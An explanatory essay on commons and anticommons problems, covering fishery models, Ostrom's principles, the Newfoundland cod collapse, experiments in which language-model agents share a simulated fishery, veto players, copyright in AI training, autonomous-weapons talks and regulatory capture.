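Under open access, anyone may bring a boat. Each boat catches 0.01X, which sells for 0.1X. Fishing is profitable as long as 0.1X exceeds the boat's cost of 2, so boats keep arriving until the stock falls to 20. At that level, the stock grows by 0.4 × 20 × 0.8, or 6.4, a year. It takes 32 boats to catch that much, and their total revenue of 64 equals their total cost.

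A sole owner would stop adding boats much sooner. With E boats, the stock settles at 100 − 2.5E and yearly profit is 8E − 0.25E², which is highest at 16 boats. The table compares sole ownership with open access and shows what happens if better engines cut the cost of a boat from 2 to 1.

| | Stock | Boats | Catch | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | 60 | 16 | 9.6 | 64 |
| Open access | 20 | 32 | 6.4 | 0 |
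| Sole owner, cheaper boats | 55 | 18 | 9.9 | 81 |
| Open access, cheaper boats | 10 | 36 | 3.6 | 0 |

Under open access, twice as many boats therefore catch a third less fish. That is severe overuse, but the fishery could keep producing 6.4 a year forever.

Cheaper fishing pushes an open-access fishery towards collapse. With the new engines, the catch drops by almost half, and the fishermen still make no profit because their savings attract more boats. If a boat cost only 0.2, the stock would fall to 2 and the catch to about 0.8. Better equipment helps the sole owner of a fishery but depletes an open one, which fits Hardin's claim that the problem has no purely technical solution.

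A minimum viable stock can cause collapse without any change in costs. Suppose that fish die faster than they breed once the stock falls below 25, perhaps because they have trouble finding mates. At 25, a boat still earns 2.5 and costs 2, so the fleet keeps fishing and pushes the stock below that level. Fishing stops being profitable only when the stock reaches 20, and by then even a total ban would not prevent collapse.

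The number of users matters too. If a few companies each choose how many boats to run based only on their own long-run profit, their combined profit shrinks as more companies join, as it did in Buchanan and Yoon's parking lot.

A single controller again gets the most out of the resource, but in this model anyone who can limit the number of boats could achieve the same result. A public authority could leave the fishery open and charge 4 a year for each boat, which would raise the cost of a boat to 6 and bring the stock to 60. It would collect the 64 that the owner would have kept. A village that limited itself to 16 boats could share the same 64 among its members.

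Ownership does not guarantee a healthy stock either. The owner above values next year's money as much as this year's. If it discounted future profit at 10% a year, it would keep a stock of about 52, and at 40% a year only about 37. If fishing cost almost nothing, an owner who could earn more than 40% a year elsewhere would make the most money by catching every fish and investing the proceeds. Li and colleagues warn that missing property rights are not the only cause of resource degradation.

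Hardin thought private property could protect resources that people can fence, but that air and water needed coercive laws or taxes. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's article influential but "conceptually flawed", because it blamed free will in a finite world and leaned towards coercion when Gordon and other economists were already analysing property rights. Hardin saw a danger in his own remedy, writing that administrators are "singularly liable to corruption" and that the great challenge was to keep them honest.

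### Ostrom's reply

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom objected that Hardin had described a pasture with no rules, and that real commons usually have them. Hardin later conceded that he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons. Ostrom studied irrigation systems, inshore fisheries, forests and mountain pastures that communities had managed themselves, some for centuries.

One of Elinor Ostrom's cases was Törbel, a Swiss village whose written rules for its high pasture date back to 1517. No villager could send more cows up in summer than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check this easily, since everyone knew how much hay a family had. The official who caught offenders kept half the fine.

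From such cases, and from others that failed, Ostrom drew eight design principles, which Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, restates:

- Everyone knows the boundaries of the resource and who may use it.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is in keeping with what they must contribute.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
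- Those who monitor use are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties depend on how serious the offence is.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Outside governments accept the users' right to organise.
- In a large system, small groups manage their own parts within larger bodies.

The prisoner's dilemma helps explain several of these. Suppose a user earns 4 by holding back when the others do, and 5 by cheating. A fine deters cheating if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is more than 1, the gain from cheating. Penalties can therefore be milder when monitoring is good. A fine of 3 is enough if monitors catch half of all cheats, but it has to exceed 10 if they catch one in ten.

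Users who meet year after year can also punish a cheat by abandoning restraint themselves. If mutual cheating earns each of them 2, this threat deters cheating as long as they value next year's income at least a third as much as this year's. But a bad season can look like cheating, and users who permanently abandon restraint after one suspicious year will destroy the arrangement by mistake. Penalties that start small help the arrangement survive such errors.

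Li and colleagues describe a model of irrigation, by Franz Weissing and Ostrom, in which larger fines may not reduce theft. A farmer upstream may steal water, and the farmer waiting downstream may keep watch at a cost. If the fine goes up, the downstream farmer can watch less often and still deter the same amount of theft. The rate of theft depends instead on the cost of watching and the expected reward. Suppose that watching costs 1, catches a thief half the time and earns a reward of 4 when it does. The downstream farmer then breaks even if the upstream farmer steals half the time, and the rate of theft settles there. Doubling the reward would halve that rate. In this model, Törbel's practice of letting the official keep half the fine makes good sense because it rewards watching.

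### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people can keep agreements that no outside authority enforces. Groups of eight students repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool that paid less per token as the group put more in. When students had 25 tokens each and could not talk or punish one another, they earned about 21% of the pool's maximum return. One discussion raised this to about 55%, and a discussion before every round raised it to about 73%, although anyone could break a promise without penalty.

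Students who could pay to fine each other but couldn't talk reached only about 37%, or 9% after subtracting the fees and fines. Groups that talked once and then chose to set up their own system of fines did best, reaching about 93%, or 90% after costs. Those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, because other groups had the same option and turned it down.

The benefit of talking has held up better than the benefit of punishment. Janssen, Lee and Tyson report that researchers have replicated both benefits in a range of laboratory dilemmas, contrary to the standard prediction that neither talking nor punishment would matter. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes an experiment with a simulated landscape of tokens, in which Ostrom and her colleagues again found that talking did more than penalties. Cason and Gangadharan, in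 *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (2016), found that fines between users increased neither cooperation nor the yield, with or without discussion.

Eight students who can talk to one another can cooperate more easily than a large group can. Each of N equal users bears only 1/N of the damage it does, so a user among a thousand has almost no private reason to hold back. Members of larger groups also find it harder to talk to and watch one another. Ostrom's last principle addresses this by organising users into layers of small groups. This works best where local use does local damage, as on a coastline that fishing villages can divide among themselves, and is harder to apply to the atmosphere, which nobody can divide.

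Ostrom's long-lived cases prove that self-government can work, which refutes Hardin's claim that ruin is inevitable. But they don't establish how often it works, because commons that failed centuries ago left fewer records than those that survived.

### The cod off Newfoundland

In July 1992, after nearly five centuries of fishing, Canada closed the commercial fishery for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. The catch had peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. By common estimates, the stock had shrunk by about 99% since the early 1960s.

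Open access explains the early part of the cod's decline. In the 1960s, trawlers from many countries fished outside Canada's narrow coastal waters with no effective limit on the total catch. In 1977 Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles, which put most of the cod under one government's control. Foreign fleets kept fishing the edges of the Grand Banks beyond that line, but when the stock finally collapsed, Canada had the power to set most of the catch.

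That authority had bad information. Government scientists overestimated the cod stock during the 1980s, partly because they relied on the trawlers' catches. In the Gordon-Schaefer model, the catch per boat falls in step with the stock, so it is a good guide to how many fish remain. But the cod crowded together as their numbers fell, and the trawlers got better at finding them, so catches stayed high while the stock shrank.

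By 1989 the scientists had revised their estimates, and their advice implied a quota of about 125,000 tonnes. The government set it at 235,000 because a deeper cut would have closed fish plants and put many people out of work, so scientific error can't explain the last few years. Researchers still dispute how much each cause contributed, and some also point to unusually cold water. The political pressure came from plants, crews and towns with a shared interest in the next season, so the case looks more like a government unwilling to impose a loss than capture by one firm.

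The cod didn't recover when the fishing stopped. *Collapse and recovery times in non-linear harvesting with demographic stochasticity* (2019) describes a common explanation, *depensation*, in which a small population grows more slowly per fish than a larger one. In the extreme form, a population below a critical size is certain to die out. The northern cod probably had not fallen below that size, because the stock later grew enough for Canada to reopen inshore fishing in 2006 and end the moratorium in 2024. The first quota after the moratorium was 18,000 tonnes, about 2% of the 1968 catch.

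### Which parts of AI can run out?

AI depends on a chain of resources, often called the AI stack. Garrido-Merchán divides it into energy, computing power, data, models, and the shared knowledge and tests that the field uses to measure progress. He treats all five as commons because even a resource that anyone can copy needs people to maintain it. This definition is useful for asking who maintains each resource, but it is too broad to predict collapse, which depends on whether using a resource damages it.

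Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so nobody can overuse them. But two computing jobs can't use the same processor at once, so public pools such as the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC can become overcrowded. A processor is free again as soon as a job ends, so too much demand causes queues rather than collapse. Pooled computing is also easier to protect than a fishery, because keeping people out of a data centre is easy.

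Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, can be depleted much as a fishery can. If developers train a model on a test's questions and answers, even by accident, a high score stops being evidence of skill. The test then loses its value for everyone, and waiting doesn't restore it. Test-makers can keep some questions secret, which is a version of Ostrom's clear boundaries, but others then have to trust whoever holds them.

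Training data is a mixed case because copying a web page doesn't use it up, but the server that delivers it has limited capacity. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions small code-hosting sites that went down because too many AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages, were downloading from them at once.

Website owners can also stop letting crawlers collect their text. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) audited about 14,000 web domains whose text appears in common AI training collections. Within a year, website owners had used robots.txt, a file of instructions to crawlers, to close off at least 5% of the text in C4, one large collection, and at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4.

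These figures measure only whether sites permit crawling. A crawler can ignore robots.txt, and old copies of the pages still exist. The figures also don't prove that overuse caused the closures, since many publishers want payment whether or not crawlers strain their servers. But the incentives are the same as in Hardin's pasture. A developer gains all the benefit of an aggressive crawl, while the closures that follow can also shut out archivists and academic researchers. Closures also lead to the opposite problem, too many vetoes, because once thousands of sites can each refuse, anyone who wants a broad collection needs permission from all of them.

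### When language models share a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) also puts AI agents in charge of a commons, using a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of a language model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish population collapses. The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

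Most of the fifteen models failed to sustain the resource. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full twelve months in 53% of runs, and many smaller models destroyed it in the first month. The agents running on those smaller models got 20 tons each, when taking 10 tons a month for a year would have given each of them 120.

Greed alone doesn't explain that well, because a selfish agent would also want the 120. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of the group's actions. The agents did much better with a prompt that told them how much they could all take before the stock would shrink. The prompt was based on a moral idea, considering what would happen if everybody did the same, but it also spared the agents the arithmetic, so the improvement isn't clear evidence of moral reasoning. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate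 or Collapse"* (2025) found that large models could cooperate with or without the prompt, while smaller ones failed without it.

When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer who cared only about its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. Talking reduced overuse by 21%, and it had also helped Ostrom's students.

Willis and colleagues tested much larger groups, of up to 256, without communication. They had three models write strategies for either a selfish or a public-spirited user, then ran the strategies against each other. In their shared-resource game, a user can take a restrained amount or twice as much, and if everyone takes double in the first round, the resource is permanently lost. They then simulated users who copied whichever kind of assistant had earned its owner more. In larger groups, selfish assistants took over and total earnings fell. The strategies were anonymous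 and couldn't negotiate or single out a cheat for punishment, so they lacked most of what Ostrom found in lasting commons. Thousands of assistants sharing one online service may face similar conditions.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents govern themselves. Five agents share a lake, and each needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent that falls short uses up its savings, and once they are gone it drops out for good. The agents can write laws as short computer programs, test them and adopt them by majority vote. The laws can cap catches, move money or expel a member. Rehm ran eight models, mostly small or mid-sized, five times each.

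When fish were plentiful, groups that could make laws got through all twelve rounds without anyone starving in 75% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups that could only talk. The difference is suggestive but not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can feed only four agents. There, groups without laws never avoided starvation, and groups with laws avoided it in 2.5% of runs.

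Part of that failure was due to the lake itself. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a related experiment, calculates what an ideal planner could sustain before judging the agents, which helps distinguish mismanagement from a resource that was never sufficient. By that standard, Rehm's groups did have options. They could expel one member early or save up while fish were plentiful. When Rehm gave them a stocked treasury at the start, eleven runs (27.5%) ended without anyone starving, and in ten of those the group kept all five members.

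Rehm also let one agent pass laws without a vote. This dictator approved every expulsion, but only 15% of its groups avoided starvation, and 40 runs are too few to establish such a small improvement. A single controller who doesn't need votes can still act too late or write bad laws.

Under majority voting, the agents often proposed expelling someone and then voted the proposal down. To test why, Rehm took a conservation law that one group had passed, with an expulsion clause that had not yet been applied, and put different versions to a vote in matched ballots. The law won 8% of votes when the expulsion was immediate and the preview named the agent who would have to leave. It won 55% when the expulsion lay in the future and the preview showed no one being expelled.

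## How do many separate vetoes block change?

Property can go to waste when too many people can keep others from using it, unlike fishing grounds, which wear out because no user can exclude the others. Heller explained Moscow's empty storefronts this way. The reforms of the early 1990s split the rights to each storefront among different holders. In a typical case, one body could sell the premises, another had the right to the proceeds, and others could lease the premises, collect the rent, occupy them or decide their use. *Duality in Property*, by Parisi, Schulz and Depoorter, lists local, regional and federal agencies and the mafia among those who could keep a tenant out. A shopkeeper needed all of them to agree, while a trader could open a kiosk on the pavement with far fewer permissions.

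Heller calls such property an *anticommons*, a word the legal scholar Frank Michelman coined in 1982 for a case he thought almost never existed in practice, such as a wilderness preserve that anyone could sue to protect. Heller's version needs only a limited number of owners who can block one another, which is much more common.

### The price of a second permit

Buchanan and Yoon's imagined car park shows how this waste can arise even when every owner wants the property used. Suppose a space is worth 12 − Q/10 dollars to a driver when Q cars park in the lot. At 120 cars, the lot is no better than the free parking a mile away. A single owner who charges $6 attracts 60 cars and collects $360, the most the lot can yield.

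Now suppose one person sells green permits, another sells red ones, and every driver needs both. If each permit costs $3, drivers still pay $6 and the sellers get $180 each. But the green seller can do better by raising her price to $4. Ten drivers leave, her revenue rises to $200, and the red seller's falls to $150. Their combined revenue falls by $10, but she has no reason to care about his loss.

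If the red permit costs r dollars, the green seller earns the most by charging 6 − r/2, and the same rule applies to the red seller. Both sellers are following this rule only when each charges $4. Drivers then pay $8 for the two permits, 40 cars park, and the sellers collect a total of $320 instead of $360.

With n sellers, each charges 12/(n + 1) dollars and 120/(n + 1) cars park. The sellers' combined revenue is 4n/(n + 1)² of the maximum, or 56% for five sellers. Buchanan and Yoon open their article with an older example of the same problem. Adam Smith remarked in 1776 that the Danube was of little use to Bavaria, Austria and Hungary because none of them controlled its whole course.

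With ten sellers, about 11 cars park and each driver pays about $10.90. If ten people could each put cars in the lot instead, about 109 cars would park, in spaces worth about $1.09 each. Both arrangements yield about $119 because the total value of the lot with Q cars, Q(12 − Q/10), is a parabola symmetric about its peak at 60 cars, and both outcomes are about 49 cars from that peak.

When the demand line is curved, having too many users can be worse than having too many sellers. Suppose a space is worth 12(1 − Q/120)² dollars when Q cars are parked, so that its value drops steeply as the first cars arrive and then levels off. Two sellers together get 86% of the maximum and two users get 84%, but ten sellers get 29% and ten users only 16%.

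Many real permits come one after another, which Parisi and colleagues call a "vertical" anticommons. If the green seller announces her price first, she can charge $6, because she knows the red seller will do best by charging only $3. Drivers pay $9 in total, 30 cars park, and total revenue falls to $270, or 75% of the maximum. Two offices that issue permits in sequence can therefore waste more than two that act at the same time.

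In Sardinia in 1999, Buchanan came across the case of an investor who wanted to build a seaside resort with a hunting preserve but needed permits from several agencies, including the tourist board, a hotel and restaurant agency and the wildlife protection agency. Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that the model fits such cases only loosely, because officials don't usually keep the fees and may need a reason to refuse. An official who cares deeply about wildlife may also turn down any compensation. Such a refusal could be good for the public, since some blocked projects would have done more harm than good.

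### Why divided rights stay divided

The two permit sellers stay apart even though they would gain $40 by merging. Parisi and colleagues argue that property is easier to split than to put back together. An owner can divide a property alone, but the people who hold the pieces have to bargain with one another to recombine them.

In the lot with ten permits, each seller earns about $12. Suppose a developer trying to buy all ten has bought nine. The developer will set a single price for those nine, which leaves only two independent sellers, so the last holder now earns $160 and would not sell for less. Every holder therefore wants to sell last, and the developer may never get started, even though the lot would earn three times as much if one owner held all the permits.

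The developer could offer a contract that takes effect only if all ten holders sign. That would remove the advantage of waiting until the others have sold, but any holder could still refuse to sign without a larger share.

### Policies that every veto player accepts

Political scientists ask which changes the veto players would all prefer to the status quo, because laws and treaties don't usually have a price. *Decision Making in Political Systems* calls the set of these changes the *winset* and uses its size to measure how easily policy can change.

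Suppose two veto players must agree on how many months of safety testing to require. Count the present requirement as 0, so that 2 means two months more and −1 means one month less. Each player has a favourite policy and prefers whatever is closest to it. A player whose favourite is 2 will accept anything between 0 and 4, since all of those are closer to 2 than the status quo is. A player whose favourite is 6 will accept anything between 0 and 12. The winset is therefore everything between 0 and 4. Adding a third veto player has very different effects depending on what that player wants:

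| Third player's favourite | What the third player accepts | What all three accept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 | −2 to 0 | Nothing |

The player at 3 changes nothing, and neither would fifty more players between 2 and 6. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) calls such players "absorbed" and gives the example of the French president, who must sign government ordinances. This requirement makes no difference when the president and the parliamentary majority are on the same side. But when President Mitterrand, a socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances. The majority then had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he couldn't veto.

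The number of veto players matters because a larger group is more likely to include someone who dislikes the change. If every member has a veto and independently has a 2% chance of preferring the status quo, the chance that at least one will block a proposal is 18% with ten members and 92% with 128. Even so, some assemblies have given every member a veto, as the Polish parliament did with its *liberum veto*.

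Stable alliances can also create vetoes. In Tsebelis's example of a parliament with five equal parties, any three can pass a law, so no party has a veto as long as alliances shift from vote to vote. Once three form a lasting government, each of them can block change. He also cites the European Community, where governments had long decided by unanimity in practice. The Single European Act of 1987 let them pass many laws by a large majority instead, and they completed the single market within five years. But the new voting rule was not the only reason, since they had adopted the Act largely because they already wanted a single market.

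When the third player's favourite is −1, nothing can pass because no change would benefit all three. Better negotiating procedures wouldn't help unless someone changed their mind or offered compensation. This differs from deadlock, in which the winset contains something but the status quo stands anyway. For example, the players at 2 and 6 would both gain from any policy between 0 and 4, but one wants 2 and the other wants to get as close to 4 as possible. If they are still arguing when the session ends, the status quo stands and neither gets that gain.

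Tsebelis doesn't treat resistance to change as a defect in itself. People who like the status quo, such as those whose civil rights it protects, have good reason to want many vetoes. He also notes that when legislators can't act, judges and officials may make policy in their place.

### The joint-decision trap

Vetoes can also keep a bad policy in place after most of the people who pay for it want to end it. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described this in 1988 as the *joint-decision trap*. One of his examples was the European Community's farm policy, which guaranteed high prices to farmers and left the Community with huge surpluses of grain and butter. He traced the problem to two conditions. Central decisions needed the member governments' consent, and that consent had to be unanimous or nearly so. He found the same conditions in programmes that Germany's federal and state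 governments ran jointly.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when negotiations fail. If governments have no common policy yet, each remains free to act alone. Once they have one, it stays in force for all of them, so governments that benefit from it have little reason to compromise.

Suppose ten governments each pay 10 into a programme that returns 12 to three of them and 5 to each of the other seven. The programme costs 100 in total and returns only 71. Ending it would cost the three winners 2 each, so they veto the change. The other seven would gain 5 each, or 35 in total, and could easily pay the winners the 6 they would lose. But each winner can hold out for more than 2, and the seven have to agree on how to split the payment.

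If changing the decision rule also requires unanimity, the governments that benefit from the trap can veto the change. Scharpf thought governments could do better if they treated the matter as a shared problem, but that this attitude was hard to sustain when they were arguing over money. The trap in farm policy eventually loosened in 1992, when the Community cut guaranteed prices sharply and compensated farmers with direct payments.

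### Doubts about veto-player analysis

Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, accepts that people with vetoes use them to protect their interests, but doubts that the more precise theory of veto players can be tested. Researchers have to decide who really has a veto, whether different vetoes are equivalent, and what each veto holder wants. They often infer these preferences from the behaviour they are trying to explain.

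One study of pension reform found that the British government, which supposedly faced no other veto players, made significant concessions. The study explained this by treating parts of the government as separate veto players. Ganghof objects that ministers may have realised their original plan would be more expensive or lose more votes than they had expected. Researchers cannot test the theory if they can add veto players whenever a prediction fails.

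Tsebelis tested his theory on labour laws in European democracies. As he expected, the most ideologically divided governments passed about one fewer law than single-party governments. Ganghof points out that the result depended heavily on four unusual governments, three of which had been in office for a very long time. The test also relied on experts' ratings of how left-wing or right-wing each party was. These ratings are a poor guide to what a party wants from a particular law, so Tsebelis could have blamed them instead of the theory if the test had failed.

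Ganghof also questions the assumption that a player will accept any improvement. An opposition party may lose votes by helping the government succeed. He measures this with a *sacrifice ratio*, which is the greatest distance from its favourite policy that a player will accept, divided by the distance from that favourite to the status quo. A player with a ratio of 1 accepts anything better than the status quo. If the player at 6 has a ratio of 0.6, it accepts only policies within 3.6 of its favourite, so it rejects anything below 2.4. The player at 2 then has to offer at least 2.4 instead of its own favourite.

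If the ratio falls below 1/3, the two players can't agree on anything, even though both prefer a policy of 3 to the status quo. Electoral rivalry alone can therefore cause deadlock. Such rivalry also makes a veto player's motives harder for outsiders to judge, since a party that rejects a compromise may like the policy and object only to sharing credit for it.

### Do patents block medical research?

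In laboratory experiments, where researchers know what each participant stands to gain, the economist John Cadigan and colleagues (2009) had buyers negotiate with several sellers, all of whom had to agree. Sellers often held out for more, and on average they earned more by doing so. But when the groups could bargain over several rounds, nearly all the deals eventually went through. Holding out therefore delayed deals more than it prevented them, at least in small groups that faced no outside complications.

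Vanneste and colleagues (2006) compared commons and anticommons problems directly and found that participants behaved more selfishly in the anticommons. Buchanan and Yoon's symmetry between the two problems assumes that people pursue only their own profit, so it doesn't rule out this difference. If many people restrain themselves out of decency, they may be less willing to lower a price than to take less from a shared pool.

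Medical patents offer a test outside the laboratory. US law began encouraging universities to patent publicly funded research in 1980. In 1998 Heller and the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg warned that patents on genes and research tools could create an anticommons in drug development.

John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen (2003) interviewed about 70 lawyers, managers and scientists to find out whether this was happening. Almost none could name a promising project that patents on research tools had stopped. Companies bought licences, found ways around the patents, challenged them in court or used the inventions without permission. In a later survey of academic biomedical researchers, about 1% said that a patent had delayed their work by more than a month, and none had abandoned a project because of one. Only about 5% regularly checked for patents. They had more trouble getting physical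 materials, such as cell lines, because other scientists turned down about a fifth of requests.

Interviews can miss projects that nobody ever proposed, so other researchers have looked for effects in publications and products:

- Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2007) studied 169 scientific papers whose findings were also the subject of a patent. After the patent office granted the patent, citations to the paper fell by about 10% to 20% compared with what they would have expected.
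- Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications, and also made use of the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. They found that gene patents had no important effect on later research or product development.
- Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman (2015) studied patents that US courts had struck down. Later inventors then cited those inventions about 50% more on average. The increase appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments but not in drugs, and came from small firms building on the inventions of large ones.

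The three studies give little support to the fear that patents broadly block drug research. But they mostly measure what happens when one patent exists or disappears, while Heller and Eisenberg were worried about many patents with different owners. The studies are therefore better evidence on whether a single veto does harm than on whether adding more vetoes increases it.

The interviews also suggest that medical research avoided gridlock partly because scientists ignored the patents. A university laboratory can use a patented method without the owner noticing, but a shopkeeper can't secretly occupy a storefront on a Moscow street. Heller and Eisenberg's warning might prove more accurate if patent owners could easily detect every use and chose to enforce their rights.

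### Copyright and the training of AI

AI developers train language models on text and images that belong to millions of people. In an article on copyright, Ponton argues that this makes AI vulnerable to an anticommons. She warns that if all those owners gained an effective right to refuse, it could mean the end of AI.

The comparison with Moscow is weaker than it appears, because a shopkeeper needed every permission, while a developer can leave out one novel and train almost the same model. An author who withholds a book therefore can't block the model. Parisi and colleagues describe rights on a scale from *complements*, which are useful only together, to *substitutes*, which can replace each other. If drivers could use either a green permit or a red one, the two sellers would compete and push the price towards zero. Authors whose books are easy to replace may likewise struggle to get paid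 much.

Owners of collections that are harder to replace, such as a large archive of scientific journals, have more bargaining power. Before training, a developer can drop an author who asks for too much. But if a court could order the developer to destroy a finished model because it had used one book without permission, that book's author could demand far more than the book was worth to the developer at the start.

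Reaching millions of owners is expensive even if none of them holds out. If a developer spent $100 to find and sign up each of five million authors, it would spend $500 million before paying any royalties. A very large company might be able to afford that, but a university probably couldn't.

Authors can veto the use of their books only where the law requires their permission. In June 2025 a US judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic's training of its models on books was fair use, which requires no permission, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle the claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. A large number of owners therefore doesn't by itself make a deal impossible. The settlement covered only past conduct, though, and gave Anthropic no licence to train on those authors' books in future.

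Ponton suggests several ways to bring owners together, including private intermediaries and a compulsory licence, which would let developers use works in return for a payment set by law. She also proposes borrowing from bankruptcy law, where a court can send all claims against a company to a single trust. The developer would then deal with one trust instead of millions of owners. These approaches would make bargaining easier, but somebody would still have to decide what the works were worth.

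The anticommons argument also leaves out the effect of weaker copyright on the supply of new work. Copyright is supposed to give people a reason to produce it. If AI developers can take everything for free, and their models replace some of the writing they were trained on, there may be less new writing for anyone to use. Removing too many rights to refuse in order to avoid an anticommons could therefore create a commons problem.

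### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent 13 years discussing *lethal autonomous weapons*, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the 128 countries that have ratified the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

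A 2021 review conference failed to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons and sent the subject back to a group of experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the Swiss delegation complained afterwards that some countries were misusing the consensus rule to block changes. In 2023 the parties gave the experts a new mandate to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

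The parties met again that November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) describes how Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and how the United States then proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. The delegates reached a compromise at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

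| Question | What supporters of a treaty wanted | What the conference agreed |
|---|---|---|
| What will countries do? | Negotiate rules | "Elaborate" an instrument |
| Will the result be binding? | Yes | Undecided |
| How long will it take? | One year, in the Red Cross's proposal | Two years |

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thoni, said only that some delegations had objected to the word. He expected the next two years to clarify which weapons countries could prohibit and which they could regulate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding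 treaty.

The convention has 128 possible vetoes, but most of the countries supported work towards a treaty, so removing a hundred of their vetoes would probably not have changed the outcome. The countries that wanted the least change determined the winset, the set of proposals that could pass. The United States was willing to move slightly from the status quo by discussing voluntary guidelines, and Russia seems to have wanted even less change. The agreed text is about as small a change as one would expect from those positions.

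If Russia and the United States are better off without binding rules, there is no treaty that all 128 countries would prefer, so the talks are not deadlocked. The outcome could still be a governance failure, because the process is also meant to protect civilians, who have no veto. But if either government would accept limits it could trust its rivals to keep, the talks look more like a stag hunt, and better verification might help more than further debate over wording. A government in either position might refuse a binding treaty, so their public statements don't settle which case applies.

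Russia's objection is harder to explain as just unwillingness to obey new rules, because additions to this convention, called protocols, bind only the countries that accept them. Russia could have let others negotiate a protocol and then declined to join. It may have expected a protocol to put pressure on it anyway, or to make its weapons harder to sell.

Countries that want a treaty can also avoid Russia's veto by negotiating one outside the convention. Stern noted in 2021 that campaigners were already considering this route, which had largely worked for anti-personnel landmines. However, the treaty wouldn't bind the major military powers that stayed out. If countries stay with the convention, they will need consensus again to complete the new instrument, and Løvold warns that opponents could use further delaying tactics if others try to adopt it as a binding protocol.

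## How does one actor capture a process meant to serve many?

A company that wants to control the rules has to influence the people who make them, because it has no vote in a parliament and no veto at a treaty conference. It often meets little resistance, even when its influence harms far more people than it helps.

### Why a few can defeat many

Suppose a new rule would be worth $100 million to one firm and would cost 50 million people $4 each. The public would lose $200 million, twice what the firm would gain. But the firm can spend $20 million on lobbying and still gain $80 million if it wins, while most of the 50 million will never hear of the rule, and hardly any of those who do would give up an evening to save $4.

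Mancur Olson explained this pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If each of the 50 million people harmed by the rule gave 50 cents to a campaign against it, the campaign would have $25 million, more than the firm spent. But a person who keeps the 50 cents gets the same protection if the campaign succeeds, so each person does better by not contributing. Economists call this *free riding*, and it is a form of the prisoner's dilemma with many players.

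An industry with several firms faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If ten firms would each gain $10 million from a rule and the lobbying costs $20 million, no firm will pay for it alone. They have to agree to pay $2 million each, which is fairly easy if they already belong to the same trade association and would notice if one didn't pay. Capture by an industry therefore requires a few firms to coordinate while many other people fail to. The two families of governance failure have a common cause, because the captor profits from a coordination breakdown among the people it harms.

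US limits on sugar imports are a common example. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann cites a 1994 estimate that the limits created 2,261 jobs and cost the country $1.16 billion, or more than $500,000 per job.

Olson's logic has exceptions. The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull points out that large, scattered groups such as retirees, patients and consumers have often won representation. He thinks such groups have an advantage once they mobilise, because people see their demands as more legitimate than an industry's. The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver argue that a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to pay for a campaign that benefits everyone.

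### From Stigler to Peltzman

The economist George Stigler applied Olson's reasoning to regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, whereas economists had often assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. A government can subsidise an industry, keep new competitors out or fix prices, and the industry can give politicians votes, campaign money and jobs in return. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler concluded from Olson's work that a compact group of producers would beat unorganised consumers.

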